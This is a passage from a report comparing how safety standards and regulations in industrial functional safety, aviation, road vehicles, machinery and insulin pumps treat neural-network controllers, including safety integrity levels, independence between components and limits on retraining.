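The objection about feedback still stands. TR 5469 represents an AI system as three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. According to a note, the diagram omits the feedback loops of systems that are "tightly bound into decision loops" or change the real-world situation. Both descriptions fit every controller. An assessor could approve all three stages and still miss a network whose commands lead the aircraft into states absent from the training data. The ACAS Xu study similarly found that good properties of the networks did not ensure safe behaviour of the closed loop.

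Ladkin would require an adaptive controller to be accurate for all inputs in its operating envelope. This is the right aim, but hardly any large network could meet it literally. A usable standard would have to distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones and specify how rare the dangerous ones must be. Ladkin leaves open how to express his requirement in terms of risk, which he calls the big question.

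### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and the IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will contain requirements as well as guidance. They registered the first part as a project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes that part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all kinds of AI unless it specifies otherwise and also considers how security threats can affect safety.

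The specification is not finished. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. DIRA's webinar notice, *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard*, includes robots that decide how to behave among the intended uses. A learned flight or insulin controller also seems to fall within the scope, since it is AI inside a safety-related function. The scope alone does not determine how much evidence such a controller would need.

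Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* shortly before the group met in Sydney in October 2025. He reports that the group was moving towards asking AI developers for the ordinary disciplines of functional safety: managing requirements, tracking versions, and providing solid proof that the concept is valid. He does not discuss Ladkin's point about feedback.

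### Can a learned component have a SIL?

The dispute over SILs is partly about terminology. IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to a whole safety function. For a component such as software, it uses "systematic capability", a four-grade measure of confidence that design mistakes will not prevent the component from doing its job at a given SIL. Designers can set a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for a function that contains a neural network, but it is difficult to show that the network has the matching systematic capability, because the accepted development methods assume that someone wrote the software from a specification.

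Klüver and colleagues, one of whom is from the certification company TÜV Nord, report that engineers read the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not recommending AI even for diagnostics. The edition's software tables are narrower, listing AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. On the stricter reading, designers have to divide the function so that a conventional monitor takes over the safety requirements of the learned part. Klüver and colleagues expect the next edition to be more open to AI.

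They also describe a proposed "AI-SIL", which starts from the SIL set by the risk assessment and adjusts the required rigour for the complexity of the network's inputs and outputs. A network that reads six sensors would then need less work than one that reads camera images, even if both have the same SIL. This is a sensible way to decide how much effort to spend, but nobody has shown that a given amount of rigour produces a given failure rate. Ladkin raised the same objection about SILs for ordinary software.

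Klüver and colleagues built a small neural network to help assessors. Developers enter how well a system fulfils each item on a long list of requirements, and the network compares the answers with profiles that experts drew up for each SIL. The result measures how closely the project resembles the profile of a SIL 2 or SIL 3 project, not how often the system fails.

Kindermann reports that some people would not regulate risk reduction below SIL 1, the lowest level, too strongly. The vessel's network, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, falls in this range. He thinks it might still be good to ask for proof that the concept works, because he has seen people feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves well. He also sees a case for using AI. An engineer who used it in a safety system today would have to explain why he took the risk, but he may one day have to explain why he left out a system that would have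 prevented an accident.

Statistical testing avoids part of the dispute for functions in demand mode. Only about 300 representative demands without a failure are needed to support a claimed pfd of 10⁻² for a learned guard, however it was developed. Such testing is not feasible for a flight controller at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, so its SIL would depend almost entirely on confidence in how engineers built it.

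In Britain, the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that where no recognised standard exists, a company can argue for safety from first principles, with extra caution if the consequences are severe. It calls for alternative safety arguments because the methods used to build AI differ so much from those in the standards. It also warns that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

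### Aviation

Aviation rules set the strictest target and reward independence most clearly. For large aeroplanes, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable. Developers assign each piece of software an assurance level from A, the most critical, to E. Flight control software for an unstable aircraft is level A.

If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, the industry's development guidelines allow lower levels for the parts. Both can be level B, or one can be A and the other C. A developer might therefore build a network to level C if an independent level A system could keep the aircraft flying.

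EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning fits this arrangement better than it fits a network on its own. It covers networks that help people or work with them as a team, but does not yet cover advanced automation that acts by itself. A stabilising network acts too fast for a pilot to supervise each command, so the guidance probably does not cover it. EASA also expects limits on learned components at levels A and B until there is more experience with them.

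The guidance covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data without known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning and any learning in service. A network trained to copy an existing control law would meet this condition, but one trained to fly by trial and error in a simulator would not. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules for trustworthy AI.

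The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Its planned first version covers only supervised learning that ends before the product enters service. Engineers would document where the data came from, how they trained the network, and how well it performs on new data. Assessors could then judge a project much more easily, but good training records do not demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

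### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. At ASIL D, hazardous hardware failures must occur at a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This limit applies to random faults, such as a broken circuit, but not to a neural network that misidentifies a cyclist.

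ISO 26262 also allows less stringent development of parts that are independent. Designers can split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, for example with ASIL B for each. They can even assign the whole ASIL D requirement to a conventional safety mechanism and develop the learned part under ordinary quality management. This is close to the arrangement for the steam vessel, but it is hard to use for a driverless car, where a conventional mechanism may not be able to detect the hazard.

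ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles. ISO sells the full text, but public summaries describe a safety process that runs from requirements and data to testing and monitoring in service. In the presentation *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) praise the specification for addressing the risks of AI specifically, whereas other approaches fit AI into a conventional process. They think most of it would also be useful in aircraft and spacecraft, but no aviation authority has to accept their assessment.

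ISO is already extending the specification. A February 2026 list of new projects, ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), includes one part on definitions and another on general requirements. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* lists the general requirements part as a planned International Standard, a higher status than the current specification has. That part addresses the risk that AI errors cause undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle, so in principle it covers a learned driver with no independent safety function.

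### Machinery

EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery covers products such as factory robots, but not aircraft. Its corrected text applies from 20 January 2027. Klüver and colleagues note that the regulation counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component, even if the manufacturer sells it separately from any machine.

The regulation requires manufacturers to involve an independent body in certifying systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, even while it learns, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

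How much this helps with a balancing robot depends on how "self-evolving" and "safety function" are defined. A network that the manufacturer freezes before sale may escape the compulsory independent assessment if "self-evolving" means learning in service, but it is covered if the term includes any behaviour that came from training. The manufacturer might also argue that balancing is part of the robot's normal operation and not a safety function. Prather and Keller would disagree because they consider balance part of the safety system. ISO's planned standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, may help to settle the matter.

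The regulation requires the manufacturer to reduce risks, but does not always require a separate safety function. It leaves the required reliability largely to technical standards. Without an agreed test for balance or for learned controllers, an independent assessor will have to rely heavily on judgement.

### Insulin pumps and approved change plans

The US FDA has a category for software that automatically adjusts insulin using a compatible sensor and pump. Control-IQ was the first product in it. Manufacturers must show, among other things, that treatment stays safe when the devices lose their connection. Pumps commonly handle this by returning to the patient's preset background rate. This protects the patient if the controller stops sending commands, but not if it sends a dose that looks plausible but is too high. The rules do not require a second, independent dosing controller.

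The FDA is willing to accept a controller even when much of the safety claim depends on it. Clinical trials are an important part of the evidence, along with software testing and risk analysis.

US law has also allowed predetermined change control plans since December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan and, if the FDA approves it, can make those changes without a new application. According to the FDA's guidance for AI, a plan has three parts: the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The product has to keep its intended use.

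Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain its insulin network every year on new data. The plan might fix the network's structure, require that simulated patients spend no more time with low glucose than before, and allow no dose to differ from the approved version's by more than 0.1 units. A controller that doses every five minutes could stay within that last limit and still deliver 1.2 extra units in an hour and 4.8 in four hours, so the plan should also limit the accumulated difference.

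For a small network, the manufacturer could use a verification tool to prove the limit for every input in a stated range, not just for test cases. The same idea applies to the one-variable balancing robot, whose network may differ from the old rule by at most 0.7. If the approved network differs from the rule by at most 0.4 and each retrained version stays within 0.2 of the approved network, the difference from the rule never exceeds 0.6 and the proof still holds. Each version has to be compared with the original approved network, because if it were compared only with its predecessor, the second retraining could bring the difference to 0.8, which is over the limit.

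### How the texts compare

| Text | Status | Independence | Evidence asked of the learned part | Rule for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | guidance, published 2024 | rewarded: a network outside the safety function can be level C or D | data linked to hazards, tests, suitable architecture | learning ends before use at levels A1 to C |
| TS 22440 | in development | covers AI inside the safety function and conventional protection around it | requirements for use with existing safety standards | public scope gives none |
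| EASA guidance and ED-324/ARP6983 | guidance from 2024, rules proposed in 2025, joint standard in preparation | no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and independence can lower assurance levels | records of data and training, performance on new data | learning ends before approval, and later changes need approval |
| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 | standard and specification published, new parts planned | rewarded when designers split an ASIL | safety requirements traced to data, tests and monitoring | developer reassesses the effect on safety |
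| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | applies from January 2027 | not always required | risk assessment, with an independent body for self-evolving safety functions | changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment |
| FDA rules for automated insulin dosing | in force | no second dosing controller required | clinical and software evidence, safe response to lost connections | new application, or changes under an approved plan |

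The insulin controller has the clearest route to approval, because the FDA already accepts automated dosing and has a procedure for planned changes. The unstable aircraft's network is outside EASA's current guidance because of both its autonomy and its criticality. Its designers could ask for special conditions, which aviation authorities write for a particular aircraft when existing rules do not cover a new feature. The authorities did this for the Airbus A320's fly-by-wire controls, but in that case they could examine control laws that engineers had written down.
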